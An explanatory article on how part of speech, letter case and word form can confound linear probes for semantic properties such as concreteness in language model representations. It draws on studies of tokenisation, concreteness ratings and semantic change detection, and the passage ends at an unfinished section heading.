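# Controlling for part of speech and capitalisation when probing language models for word meaning

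## What a probe for word meaning measures

A language model turns text into vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and does all its further computation on them. A probe is a small statistical model, usually a linear one, that researchers train on those vectors to find out what information they hold, while keeping the language model fixed. If a probe can predict from the vector for *hammer* that people regard a hammer as concrete, and can do the same for other words outside its training data, then the vectors hold information that correlates with concreteness. Identifying that information takes more work, because *hammer* is also a lower-case noun, and a probe can pick up its part of speech or capitalisation instead.

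*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to 2015, when Köhn, and separately Gupta and colleagues, trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. *Holmes A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues) later reviewed 274 studies of what language models encode about language, and 74% of them used this kind of classifier. Researchers had tested more models for part of speech than for any other property.

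### From text to vectors

A model's vocabulary is made up of tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. A common way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Words and Tokens*, demonstrate on the six-word text *set new new renew reset renew*. The algorithm starts from single characters, counts every adjacent pair and merges the most frequent pair into a new token. It first merges *n* and *e*, which occur together four times, then merges *ne* with *w*, and two merges later it has the prefix *re*. Real tokenisers run tens of thousands of merges, and the one for OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 200,000 tokens. Most English words end up as a single token and rarer ones as several. The split depends only on spelling, so *anyhow* in mid-sentence is one token, while *Anyhow* at the start of a sentence is two.

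The model looks up a starting vector for each token in a table, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Transformers*), each layer updates every token's vector with information from the other tokens in the text. The model's vector for a piece of text at a given layer is called the representation of that text. The original BERT, which much probing work is based on, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Masked Language Models*). Newer models are much larger. Qwen3-32B, for example, has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token.

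BERT is an encoder, so a token's representation can draw on the text on both sides. Text-generating models process text from left to right, so a token's representation draws only on what came before. Waldis and colleagues suspect that this makes representations less stable, since even *the* has a different amount of context at the start of a sentence than in the middle. In their part-of-speech probes, left-to-right models of up to 70 billion parameters did not perform as well on the twenty most common words as encoders several hundred times smaller.

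### One vector per word

Older methods such as word2vec gave each word one vector for all its uses. Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks*, call this a problem for words with several meanings. A transformer produces a new vector for each occurrence of a word in a sentence. But many semantic labels are assigned once per word, so a researcher who wants to predict them has to reduce the word's many vectors to one.

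Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, compared three ways of doing so. Write $h_\ell(w,c)$ for the representation of word $w$ in context $c$ at layer $\ell$. The three candidates are

$$e_\ell^{\text{alone}}(w)=h_\ell(w,\varnothing),\qquad e_\ell^{\text{fixed}}(w)=h_\ell(w,s(w)),\qquad e_\ell^{\text{mean}}(w)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50}h_\ell(w,s_{wi}).$$

In the first method, the model receives only the word. The second puts every word into the same sentence, "What is the meaning of the word [word]?" The third averages the word's vectors over 50 sentences from a corpus of web text. If the tokeniser had split a word, Tikhomirova and Wulff averaged the vectors of its tokens. In *Distributed word representations*, Potts calls the word-alone method "decontextualized" and the average over sentences "aggregated".

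The choice of method affected the results about as much as the choice of model. Across ten models and 58 word properties, supplying a context improved the predictions for every property, and averaging over 50 sentences worked best. The last layer never scored best on the study's main measure, so when a study uses only that layer, as Waldis and colleagues did, a poor score for a semantic property may reflect the layer more than the model. The methods also treat grammar differently. Averaging blends the noun *book* with the verb *book*, the fixed sentence puts every word in the same grammatical slot, and a word on its own gives the model no context for telling the noun from the verb.

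### Semantic labels

A semantic label is the meaning-related property that the probe predicts. Some labels apply to a word wherever it occurs, and others apply only to a single occurrence.

| Semantic label | What it records | Belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | How far a word refers to something tangible, from people's ratings | Word |
| Valence | How negative or positive a word feels, from people's ratings | Word |
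| Word sense | Which dictionary meaning a use of the word has | Occurrence |
| WordNet category | A broad class such as animal or artefact | Sense, and so an occurrence |
| Number of senses | How many meanings a dictionary lists | Word |
| Change of meaning over time | How far a word's uses in one period differ from those in another | Word, by comparing occurrences |

Ratings come from studies in which volunteers place words on a scale. The scale for smell, for example, runs from 0 (not experienced by smelling at all) to 5. Tikhomirova and Wulff took their ratings from psychNorms, a collection that also includes word frequencies and how long people take to recognise a word.

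Researchers take word senses from dictionaries, usually WordNet, an online thesaurus that lists the senses of many words. *Bank* has one sense for the financial institution and another for the side of a river, and only the sentence shows which one a writer meant. WordNet also assigns its categories to senses, so researchers who want one category per word must first choose a sense, often the most common one. The label is then wrong for some of the sentences whose vectors were averaged to represent the word.

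Dictionaries list lemmas, the forms under which words are looked up, such as *eat* for *eats*, *ate* and *eaten*. The model receives word forms, which are exact strings with their endings and capitals, so researchers studying lemmas also have to choose which string to feed in.

### Training and scoring a probe

Belinkov describes a probe as a function $g$ that maps a representation $f_\ell(x)$, taken from layer $\ell$ of model $f$, to a property $z$. The score depends on the model, its training data, the probe and the probing dataset, so it never measures the model alone.

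To probe for a property such as concreteness, a researcher passes each word through the model, stores its representation at one layer and pairs it with the human rating. The researcher then trains the probe on some of the words and tests it on the rest. Tikhomirova and Wulff drew 4,000 words at random from a list of 9,966 and split them into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, so that each part was tested once. They repeated this ten times and averaged the 50 results for each combination of property, model, layer and method of getting a vector.

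Their probe was ridge regression. It predicts the rating of word $i$ as $\hat y_i=b+w\cdot h_i$, a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation $h_i$ plus a constant, and picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (y_i-b-w\cdot h_i)^2+\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the squared error on the training words. The second penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily. Without a penalty, a probe with thousands of weights and only a few thousand words could fit the training ratings almost perfectly and learn little that carries over. The score on the test words is

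$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i (y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar y)^2},$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean rating. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 is what one gets by guessing the mean for every word. Test scores can fall below zero. When Tikhomirova and Wulff shuffled the ratings among the words as a control, they got values between −0.58 and −0.01.

Labels that are categories call for a classifier. A linear classifier has one set of weights $w_k$ for each category $k$ and turns the weighted sums into probabilities:

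$$P(k\mid h)=\frac{\exp(w_k\cdot h)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j\cdot h)} .$$

The prediction is the category with the highest probability, and accuracy is the share of test items for which the prediction matches the human label. Accuracy has to be compared with a baseline. Nouns make up 52% of Tikhomirova and Wulff's list, so a part-of-speech classifier that always predicted "noun" would be right for 52% of the words. Waldis and colleagues instead report macro F1, which weights rare and common categories equally.

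Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some favour linear probes because a larger probe may learn the task from the labels, and then its success reveals little about the representation. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) lists this among the reasons for small probes. Belinkov recounts that Pimentel and colleagues argued the opposite in 2020, saying that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information about a property a representation contains. The two sides want to measure different quantities. Most researchers studying word meaning want to know how easily a property can be read off the representation, and a linear probe suits that purpose.

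### Part of speech and letter case

*Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines parts of speech grammatically, by a word's relation to neighbouring words and the endings it takes. Words in the same class tend to have similar meanings, but they don't have to. *Cat* and *mango* are nouns, but so are *beauty*, *algorithm* and *pacing* in "his pacing to and fro". A part-of-speech tag is the label for one of these classes. The Universal Dependencies scheme, which covers many languages, has 17 tags, including a separate one for proper nouns such as *Colorado*.

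A word's part-of-speech tag can change from one occurrence to the next. For example, *book* is a verb in "book that flight" and a noun in "hand me that book". In two standard English corpora, about 85% of distinct words take only one tag, but the rest are so common that they make up 55% to 67% of running text. A study with one vector per word must still give each word a single tag, normally its most frequent one. This is a fair approximation, since giving every word its most frequent tag is right about 92% of the time in newspaper text, compared with about 97% for the best taggers.

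Letter case here means lower case (*apple*), initial capital (*Apple*) or all capitals (*APPLE*). It is also a property of each occurrence of a word, and in English it overlaps with part of speech because proper nouns take a capital. *Journal* and *medicine* are usually common nouns, but in *London Journal of Medicine* both take capitals and the proper-noun tag. A capital at the start of a sentence reflects only the word's position.

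### Confounds

Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a two-dimensional map by Coenen and colleagues (2019) of BERT's representations of *die* in many sentences. The occurrences fall into separate clusters for the singular of *dice*, the verb *to die* and the German article *die*. These three words differ in part of speech as well as meaning, so a model that encoded only part of speech could produce the same clusters. Within one cluster, however, Coenen and colleagues found the sentences ordered by how many people died, which favours meaning because part of speech cannot explain it. *Bank* would make a cleaner test than *die*, since the institution and the riverside are both nouns.

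Part of speech is a confound in this example. A confound is a property that is both related to the semantic label in the data and readable by a probe from the representation. If the concrete and abstract words on a list included the same share of nouns, knowing that a word is a noun would not help to predict its concreteness, even if the vectors clearly encoded part of speech. Training reduces a probe's error, and the probe can use any property that helps with this.

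Many properties besides grammar and spelling may affect a probe's score. Frequent words tend to be familiar, and people tend to learn them early, so a probe for any one of these properties can score well by detecting the others. Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that their analysis does not fully separate such overlapping properties.

### Readable and used

A probe's score measures how well researchers can decode a property from the language model's representations. They train the probe after the model, on a different task, so even a probe with no confounds doesn't show whether the model uses the property when it predicts words. If the score is low, the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe cannot decode.

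Belinkov describes several experiments on this gap. Ravichander and colleagues (2021) trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example, which made it useless for the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict the property from the representations. Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's representations, which improved the model's performance on sentences designed to test agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from the representations and found that a high probe score for a property did not necessarily mean that removing it would make word prediction much worse. A model may therefore make little use of a property that a probe can read, and researchers have to intervene on each property to find out whether the model uses it.

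## How part of speech can pass for meaning

Part of speech is a confound for concreteness when the concrete and abstract words in the data differ in their share of nouns and a probe can detect from a representation whether a word is a noun. The second condition nearly always holds for language models, and many current part-of-speech taggers are simple classifiers on top of a language model's representations. Whether the first condition holds depends on the semantic label and the word list.

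### A rule that uses only part of speech

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 words, half of them concrete and half abstract, with these parts of speech:

| | Nouns | Other words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Abstract | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The rule "nouns are concrete and all other words are abstract" scores 70%, because it correctly labels the 400 concrete nouns and the 300 abstract words that aren't nouns. But it labels both *hammer* and *justice* as concrete, because both are nouns.

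The rule cannot distinguish concrete nouns from abstract ones. It calls all 600 nouns concrete and is right about 400, or 67%, only because two thirds of them are concrete. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on concrete words and the accuracy on abstract words. For the nouns these are 100% and 0%, which gives 50%, the same as random guessing. For the other words, the rule's plain accuracy is 75%, but its balanced accuracy is again 50%.

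Now imagine a probe that detects concreteness itself, but imperfectly, and classifies 70% of the words in each cell of the table correctly. Unlike the noun rule, it has a balanced accuracy of 70% among nouns, but both score 70% overall, so the overall score can't distinguish them.

A short formula shows how the two conditions combine. Let $p_C$ be the share of nouns among the concrete words and $p_A$ their share among the abstract words. Let $q$ be how often the probe correctly reads whether a word is a noun, and assume that it does this equally well for nouns and other words. With as many concrete words as abstract ones, a probe that uses nothing else has an accuracy of

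$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,(2q-1)(p_C-p_A).$$

In the example, $p_C$ is 0.8 and $p_A$ is 0.4, so a probe that reads part of speech perfectly scores 70%, and one that reads it correctly 90% of the time scores 66%. The advantage over chance disappears if the two shares are equal or if the probe can only guess at part of speech.

Real lists look much like this. *Concreteness vs. Abstractness* (Tater, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde, 2022) sorts 5,438 English nouns and 1,275 verbs by their concreteness ratings, counting a word as concrete if it scored above 3 on a five-point scale. About 63% of the nouns were concrete, compared with 24% of the verbs. On the combined list, the noun rule would be right 65% of the time, with a balanced accuracy of 62%. A second version of the list leaves out words rated between 2.5 and 3.5, which are hard to classify. On that version, the rule would have 71% accuracy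 and 65% balanced accuracy, so keeping only the clear cases made part of speech a slightly better stand-in for meaning.

Tater and colleagues trained separate classifiers to label nouns and verbs as abstract or concrete, using counts of the words that occur with each noun or verb. The classifier that used verbs' direct objects had a balanced accuracy of 72%, which shows that it could pick out many of the concrete verbs. Its plain accuracy alone would suggest that it had learned almost nothing, because it labelled about 77% of the verbs correctly and calling every verb abstract would have been correct for about 76%.

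### How concreteness ratings vary with grammar

Strik Lievers, Bolognesi and Winter (2021), in *The linguistic dimensions of concrete and abstract concepts*, measured how closely grammar and concreteness are related in English. They took about 40,000 words rated from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete) and kept those that at least 95% of people know. They merged inflected forms into lemmas and gave each word the part of speech it most often has in film subtitles. Then they tested several properties one at a time.

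| Property | Mean concreteness | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Nouns 3.59, verbs 2.95, adjectives 2.49, function words 2.38, adverbs 2.08 | 26% |
| Count or mass noun | Count nouns 3.78, mass nouns 2.76 | 16% (nouns only) |
| Any common suffix | Without 3.44, with 2.77 | 9% |
| Which suffix | From 2.11 for *-ly* to 3.91 for *-er* | 40% (suffixed words only) |
| Number of meaningful parts | 0.53 lower for each extra part | 24% |
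| Origin of the word | Latin 2.86, French 2.95, other 3.21 | 1% |

Researchers score probes by this same share of variance, $R^2$, so a probe that detected only part of speech would reach about 0.26 on this vocabulary. When Strik Lievers and colleagues gave more weight to words on which the raters agreed, the figure rose to 0.34. Part of speech predicted cleaner labels better, as it did in the lists of nouns and verbs.

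Part of speech still leaves about three quarters of the variance in concreteness ratings unexplained. The noun *carrot* is rated 5.0, while the noun *hope* is rated 1.19. The standard deviation among nouns is 1.03, larger than the average gap between nouns and verbs, so a list of nouns still has plenty of variation in concreteness for a probe to predict. *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens* (2026), a study of how language models encode concreteness at different layers, used only nouns, partly because their ratings vary more than those of verbs and adjectives.

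Using only nouns doesn't remove all grammatical differences. Count nouns such as *cat* take a plural and combine with numbers, while mass nouns such as *sand* generally don't. A model that writes grammatical English has to distinguish the two, so a probe may be able to detect the difference. Strik Lievers and colleagues compared 3,599 nouns that have only count senses with 801 that have only mass senses, and found a gap of about one point on the scale, which is more than the gap between nouns and verbs. These figures leave out the many nouns that are both, like *cake* in *a cake* and *some cake*.

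The properties in the table also overlap, so their shares can't be added together. For example, the suffix *-ly* mostly forms adverbs, and Latin words tend to have more parts than French ones. In a joint model, part of speech (with nouns divided into count and mass) made the largest separate contribution and origin the smallest.

The figures differ across languages and labels. Peti-Stantić, Anđel and colleagues (2021), in *The Croatian psycholinguistic database*, collected ratings for 6,000 Croatian words and found the same order for concreteness, with nouns at 3.62, verbs at 3.21, adjectives at 2.92 and adverbs at 2.66. Part of speech explained 15% of the variance in concreteness, 9% in imageability (how easily a word calls up a mental picture) and only 3% in the age at which people say they learned a word. Part of speech is therefore a much bigger problem when probing for concreteness than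 for age of learning, even with the same words and representations.

Peti-Stantić and colleagues also predicted concreteness from older word vectors, which give each word a single vector. The rank correlation between their predictions and human ratings was 0.76 overall, 0.77 for nouns, 0.70 for verbs, 0.62 for adjectives and 0.48 for adverbs. Differences between parts of speech can't explain the correlations within each one, so the vectors hold other information that goes with concreteness. The overall correlation alone would not have shown this, or how much worse the predictions were for adverbs.

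Without a breakdown by part of speech, it is easy to mistake grammatical differences between words for differences in meaning. *Signal in Noise* (2022) made a two-dimensional map of the representations from CharacterBERT, a variant of BERT that builds its word vectors from characters. The study took the positions of the parts of speech on the map as a sign that the representations capture concreteness, with nouns as the example of concrete words and adverbs as the example of abstract ones. It then used human concreteness ratings to draw an axis from the centre of all the words to a centre weighted by concreteness. But a map that sorted words purely by part of speech would also have produced an axis, because nouns have higher ratings and would have pulled the weighted centre towards themselves. Drawing the axis for nouns alone would have been a better test.

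### What the raters saw

Most of the English figures above are based on a single survey, reported in *Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas*. Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman paid more than four thousand people to rate words online in 2013, and each participant saw about 340 words. The instructions defined concrete words as those that refer to things or actions people can experience directly, and the examples included an adjective (*sweet*), a verb (*jump*) and a noun (*couch*). But the list showed only the words themselves, so, as Tater and colleagues point out, raters had no information about part of speech. The tags that researchers now use with the ratings came later, from film subtitles.

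Raters therefore had to decide for themselves which word they were looking at. *Can* received a mean rating of 4.55, so most of them presumably pictured a tin. In ordinary text *can* is nearly always an auxiliary verb, so a researcher who averages its representations over 50 sentences will pair a verb's vector with a container's rating. *Can*, *lighter* and *stop* are among the twenty words whose ratings rose most compared with an older survey. Brysbaert and colleagues attribute the largest differences between the surveys mainly to people understanding ambiguous words differently. Strik Lievers and colleagues assume that raters usually thought of a word's most frequent part of speech, which is plausible for most words but clearly not for all.

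Part of speech may also have affected the ratings directly. Strik Lievers and colleagues suggest that people rating hundreds of words might have relied on a vague sense that verbs are more abstract than nouns as a shortcut. Or they might have imagined what a word referred to, then lowered their rating when they noticed it was a verb. The researchers couldn't tell whether either happened. If either did, the labels partly reflect grammar, independently of how concrete the concepts are, and a probe that uses part of speech is partly predicting the raters' habits.

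The Croatian study offers weak evidence on this. Its predictions were too low for nouns and too high for adjectives and adverbs, and Peti-Stantić and colleagues took this as a sign that people give extra weight to a word being a noun. A simpler explanation is that statistical models with a penalty on complexity tend to pull their predictions towards the overall average, which makes them too low for a group with high ratings and too high for a group with low ones. Part of speech also explained only 2% of the variance in the errors.

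### Changes of grammar that look like changes of meaning

The same confusion can arise without a probe. To find words whose meaning has changed, researchers often compare a word's representations in texts from two periods. Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2022), in *Contextualized language models for semantic change detection*, examined two common ways of doing this. Let $u_1,\dots,u_N$ be the representations of a word's occurrences in the earlier period and $v_1,\dots,v_M$ those in the later one, with means $\bar u$ and $\bar v$. The two scores are

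$$\frac{1}{\cos(\bar u,\bar v)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\bigl(1-\cos(u_i,v_j)\bigr),$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The first compares the word's average use in each period, and the second compares every earlier use with every later one. Both rise with any difference between the vectors, whether it comes from meaning, grammar or topic.

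Kutuzov and colleagues averaged the two scores. The average had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human judgements of change on an English test set, so it picks up real changes. They then trained ELMo, an early language model that gives each occurrence of a word its own vector, on 127 million words of American text from the 1960s to the 2000s. They put the text in lower case and reduced it to lemmas so that capitals and endings couldn't affect the scores directly. They scored 690 words for each pair of neighbouring decades and examined the ten highest scores.

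None of the ten words had clearly gained or lost a sense. *Traditionally* scored 0.779 between the 1990s and the 2000s. For some reason, the 1990s texts contained far fewer uses before an adjective, as in "traditionally male". *Indirectly* scored 0.780 for the same pair of decades, although its meaning did not change, because the 1990s texts included a long article about company executives' share dealings that repeatedly mentioned people holding shares directly and indirectly. *Cell* scored only 0.695 when it acquired its mobile-phone sense, slightly below the average for all the words.

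*Traditionally* remained an adverb throughout, so a control for part of speech would not have caught the problem. Representations encode finer grammatical distinctions than a set of 17 tags. Kutuzov and colleagues found that the occurrences of *phone* formed three clusters in every decade they plotted. One contained uses as a subject ("the phone rang"), another uses as an object, and the third uses in compounds such as *phone number*. *Phone* is a noun with the same meaning in all three clusters.

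Ten words sorted by hand can't show how often such false alarms occur. Kutuzov and colleagues also doubt that every case is an error. Some linguists hold that a sense is just a cluster of similar uses. On that view, the share-dealing uses of *indirectly* are a short-lived sense, and the method correctly detected it. Whether a control, including one for part of speech, removes a nuisance or part of the meaning therefore depends on what one counts as meaning.

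### When part of speech belongs to the meaning

Some linguists argue that grammatical class is meaningful. Typical nouns describe physical objects, typical verbs describe actions and typical adjectives describe properties. A noun such as *tree* can pick out a thing on its own, whereas *give* and *blue* need other things to relate or describe. Strik Lievers and colleagues used this idea to predict how parts of speech would rank in concreteness before looking at the ratings. The ratings matched their prediction, except that adverbs were rated less concrete than function words. Their part-of-speech tags reflect how words behave in sentences and take no account of meaning, so the tagging did not guarantee this match.

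Peti-Stantić and colleagues make a similar case with *book*, which refers to an object as a noun and an action as a verb. They argue that word class adds a general frame to a word's more specific content. Hill, Reichart and Korhonen (2014) relied on the same idea when they built *SimLex-999*, a set of word pairs for people to rate by similarity of meaning. They left out pairs that mix parts of speech, such as *white* and *rabbit*, because parts of speech correspond to very broad kinds of thing, and people would struggle to say how similar two different kinds are.

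If this is right, a probe that predicts a high concreteness rating for *hammer* partly because it is a noun is using real information about the word's meaning. A researcher who removes part of speech will then also remove some of the concreteness and underestimate how much of it the representation contains. This is called over-control, which means adjusting for part of what one set out to measure.

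The argument works less well for words that aren't typical of their class, such as *conquest*, a noun for an action, and *understand*, a verb that doesn't describe a physical action. Medieval philosophers classed *ugliness* as abstract and *ugly* as concrete, the reverse of the noun rule. Peti-Stantić and colleagues cite Bird and colleagues (2001), who found that people rate English verbs as harder to picture than nouns with the same spelling. This fits the idea that class matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of class, because a noun and a verb with the same spelling can have very different meanings, as in reading a book and booking a table.

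It is also unclear whether word class can be cleanly separated from the rest of a representation. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits representations into a part shared by words of the same class, a part that belongs to the individual word, and a part specific to the combination of word and class, such as what is peculiar to *book* as a verb. In the part-of-speech analysis, the individual word's part was the largest, with a share between 0.66 and 0.85. The combination part was not independent of the other two. Across six models, 11% to 24% of it lay in directions that already carried class or word information, compared with at most 6% by chance. Subtracting an average noun or verb vector would therefore leave some grammar behind, and might also remove some of the word's own content.

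Whether to control for part of speech depends on why it correlates with the label and on what the researcher wants to claim. Sometimes the correlation is an accident of the word list. Hill and colleagues note that MEN, an older set of word pairs, leans heavily towards concrete words because its makers drew them from an image bank. Someone who took concrete words from a source like that and abstract words from a dictionary could easily end up with far too many nouns among the concrete words. An accident like this calls for a control whatever the purpose of the study, because another list won't have the same imbalance and the score might not hold up on it.

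A researcher can check for such an accident by comparing the list with a larger vocabulary. In the 1,000-word example, nouns make up 80% of the concrete words and 40% of the abstract ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. In the list by Tater and colleagues, they make up 92% and 68%, a gap of 24 points. The comparison is rough because that list has only nouns and verbs, but it suggests that the example overstates the link between being a noun and being concrete.

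The link between part of speech and concreteness may instead be a regularity of the vocabulary. Nouns are more concrete on average across some 19,000 English words, and Croatian nouns are too, so a new random sample would very likely show the same pattern. That regularity is useful for some purposes. Peti-Stantić and colleagues wanted ratings for about 100,000 unrated Croatian words, and they had no reason to discard a clue that improves the estimates. A control becomes necessary when testing whether a model represents the concreteness of individual words. To support that claim, the probe has to separate *hammer* from *justice*, and part of speech can't help because both are nouns.

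If part of speech is a real component of a word's meaning, a control can show how much of the probe's success comes from part of speech and how much from the particular word. A lower score after the control doesn't mean that the original score was false. The researcher should report both scores, because the uncontrolled one includes the contribution of part of speech to meaning and the controlled one leaves it out.

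Correlations in existing ratings can't distinguish a regularity of the vocabulary from a component of meaning, because nouns would have higher ratings in either case. Having people rate words in sentences would help, because they would know whether they were judging the noun or the verb. Strik Lievers and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Reijnierse and colleagues, which found that people rate a word's concreteness differently once they know which of its meanings to judge.

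## How capital letters and spelling shape the vectors

A model has to infer a word's part of speech from the word and its context, but letter case is already in the text it receives. A tokeniser treats *a* and *A* as different characters, just as it does *a* and *b*, so a capital can change a word's tokens and starting vectors.

### One word, many tokens

Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) point out in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4 has separate tokens for *apple*, *Apple* and *APPLE*, and three more for the same strings with a space in front. The extra three exist because tokenisers usually store a space together with the word that follows it. Nothing in the vocabulary links the six tokens. Each has its own starting vector, so the model has to learn from its training text that all six can refer to the same fruit, and that *Apple* is often a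 company.

Land and Meister (2026) found in *Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies* that GPT-4's vocabulary stores 3,784 of the 10,000 most frequent English words whole, in an average of 4.2 of the six forms, and that 771 of them have all six. Other words are whole in one form and split in another. *Together* is a single token after a space, but without the space it becomes *to* and *gether*. They found 5,178 words that a leading space affects in this way. The newer GPT-4o's vocabulary is similar in this respect. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) reduced GPT-4o's tokens to their letters, which left 91,206 distinct strings, or 72,151 after lower-casing.

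An initial capital often leaves a common word whole, whereas full capitals tend to break it up. Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, compared the tokenisers of several recent models, including Google's Gemma 4 and an older model from the French company Mistral:

| Written form | Gemma 4 | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| running | running | running |
| Running | Running | Running |
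| RUNNING | RUN + NING | R + UN + NING |
| unbelievably | un + bel + iev + ably | un + bel + iev + ably |
| UNBELIEVABLY | UN + BEL + IE + V + AB + LY | UN + B + EL + I + EV + AB + LY |

These splits affect any study that averages a word's token vectors, as well as the choice between giving the model a word alone and giving it a sentence. *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know* (2022), a study of whether probes can recover a token's letters, gives the example of *signature*, which is one token after a space but splits into *sign* and *ature* without one. A researcher who enters the word without the space would average the vectors of *ature* and *sign*, which is a different English word. Adding a space in front avoids this.

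Some tokenisers encode capitals separately from words. Land and Meister tested a design that writes *Ash* as a code for "initial capital" followed by the token for *ash*, and *ASH* as a different code followed by the same token. They based it partly on what researchers had worked out about the tokeniser of Anthropic's Claude models. In small English and Russian models, the full design, which also marks word boundaries, improved text prediction. But a probe might still detect the capital, because later layers can pass information from the code to the word's vector. The design also leaves many tokens that differ from another only in letter case, because the algorithm that builds the vocabulary can merge a code with a common word. In English, the share of such tokens fell from 37.4% to 33.6%.

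### What a capital tells a probe

In English, a capital letter can mark a name, the start of a sentence or emphasis. German writers capitalise every noun, so *Hammer* and *Gerechtigkeit* (justice) always have a capital. A probe for concreteness in German could therefore label every noun concrete just by detecting capitals.

In English the greater risk is with labels such as "person" and "place", because so many people and places have names. Suppose a researcher wants a probe to pick out people from a list of 200 names of people, 200 names of places and 600 common nouns for objects. The rule "capitalised words are people" classifies all the people and objects correctly but labels all 200 places as people. Its balanced accuracy is 87.5%, the average of 100% for people and 75% for everything else. The rule "capitalised words are places" would score the same if the researcher wanted places instead.

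On names alone, either rule has a balanced accuracy of 50%, so the researcher should check whether the probe can tell *Darwin* from *London*. It also helps to add common nouns for people and places, such as *teacher* and *village*, because the probe then has to identify people and places without capitals. A probe that succeeds only on names may have learned how personal names differ from place names without having learned what a person is.

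Part-of-speech taggers make mistakes that suggest they rely on capitals. *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers* (2023) tried two taggers on a fan wiki for the *Elder Scrolls* video games, which capitalises character attributes such as *Strength* and *Endurance*. Both taggers labelled these common nouns as proper nouns. One tagger also labelled four correctly capitalised names as common nouns, and the other did so with seven, so they can't have relied on capitals alone. The same test would work on a semantic probe. If a probe trained on ordinary text labels *Teacher* as a name but not *teacher*, it is using letter case.

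### Clusters that follow word form

The most detailed evidence on spelling comes from research on how word meanings change. Laicher, Kurtyigit and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining and Improving BERT Performance on Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, wanted to know why BERT did worse at this task than older methods that give each word a single vector. They had sentences from two periods and human judgements of how closely related pairs of uses were. One pair for *plane* had a sentence about a pilot and another about the perspective plane in drawing. Grouping the uses by these judgements gave a set of senses for each word, and comparing the groups across periods gave a score for how much the word's meaning had changed.

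Laicher and colleagues then tried to get the same results from BERT without the human judgements:

1. They gave the sentences to a version of BERT that distinguishes capitals and took a vector for each occurrence of the target word.
2. An algorithm started with every occurrence in its own cluster and repeatedly merged the two clusters that lost the least information when combined. A separate measure of how well the clusters were separated set their number, between two and ten.
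3. They compared how the occurrences from each period were distributed over the clusters. A word scored close to 0 if the distributions were similar and close to 1 if they were very different.

To find out what the clusters reflected, they compared them with other groupings of the same occurrences, such as by sense, by period or by exact word form. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index. Take every pair of occurrences and count the pairs on which two groupings agree, either because both put the pair together or because both keep it apart. If $A$ is that number, $P$ the number of all pairs and $E$ the agreement expected by chance for groups of these sizes, then

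$$\text{ARI}=\frac{A-E}{P-E}.$$

Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Suppose there are three occurrences of *plane* and three of *planes*. If the algorithm puts two of the singulars in one cluster and everything else in another, its clusters agree with word form on 10 of the 15 pairs. The number expected by chance is 7.6, so the index is $(10-7.6)/(15-7.6)$, or 0.32. With so few occurrences, misplacing just one can lower the index a lot.

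Laicher and colleagues ran the analysis on the original sentences, on sentences with every word replaced by its lemma, and on sentences with only the target word replaced.

| | Original text | All words as lemmas | Only the target as lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | | | |
| Clusters and word form, layer 1 (ARI) | 0.907 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Clusters and word form, layer 12 (ARI) | 0.389 | 0.018 | 0.077 |
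| Clusters and human senses, layer 12 (ARI) | 0.116 | 0.111 | 0.158 |
| Rank correlation with human change scores, layer 12 | 0.205 | 0.154 | 0.168 |
| **German** | | | |
| Clusters and word form, layer 1 (ARI) | 0.706 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Clusters and word form, layer 12 (ARI) | 0.439 | 0.056 | 0.150 |
| Clusters and human senses, layer 12 (ARI) | 0.119 | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| Rank correlation with human change scores, layer 12 | 0.123 | 0.427 | 0.624 |

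At layer 1, the English clusters were almost entirely groups of identical strings, with the singular separated from the plural, for example. At layer 12, the clusters still matched word form more than three times as well as they matched the human senses. The human senses were almost unrelated to word form, with an index of 0.017 in English and 0.036 in German, so a link between spelling and meaning doesn't explain why BERT's clusters followed spelling.

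The index for word form covers endings and spelling as well as letter case, so it doesn't isolate capitals. German nouns are always capitalised, so their word forms can hardly differ in case. In English, a capital at the start of a sentence creates a new word form. But the clusters barely matched the word's position in the sentence (0.012 at layer 12) and only weakly matched the number of names in the sentence (0.025). Endings therefore probably account for most of the effect.

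### Why German improved and English did not

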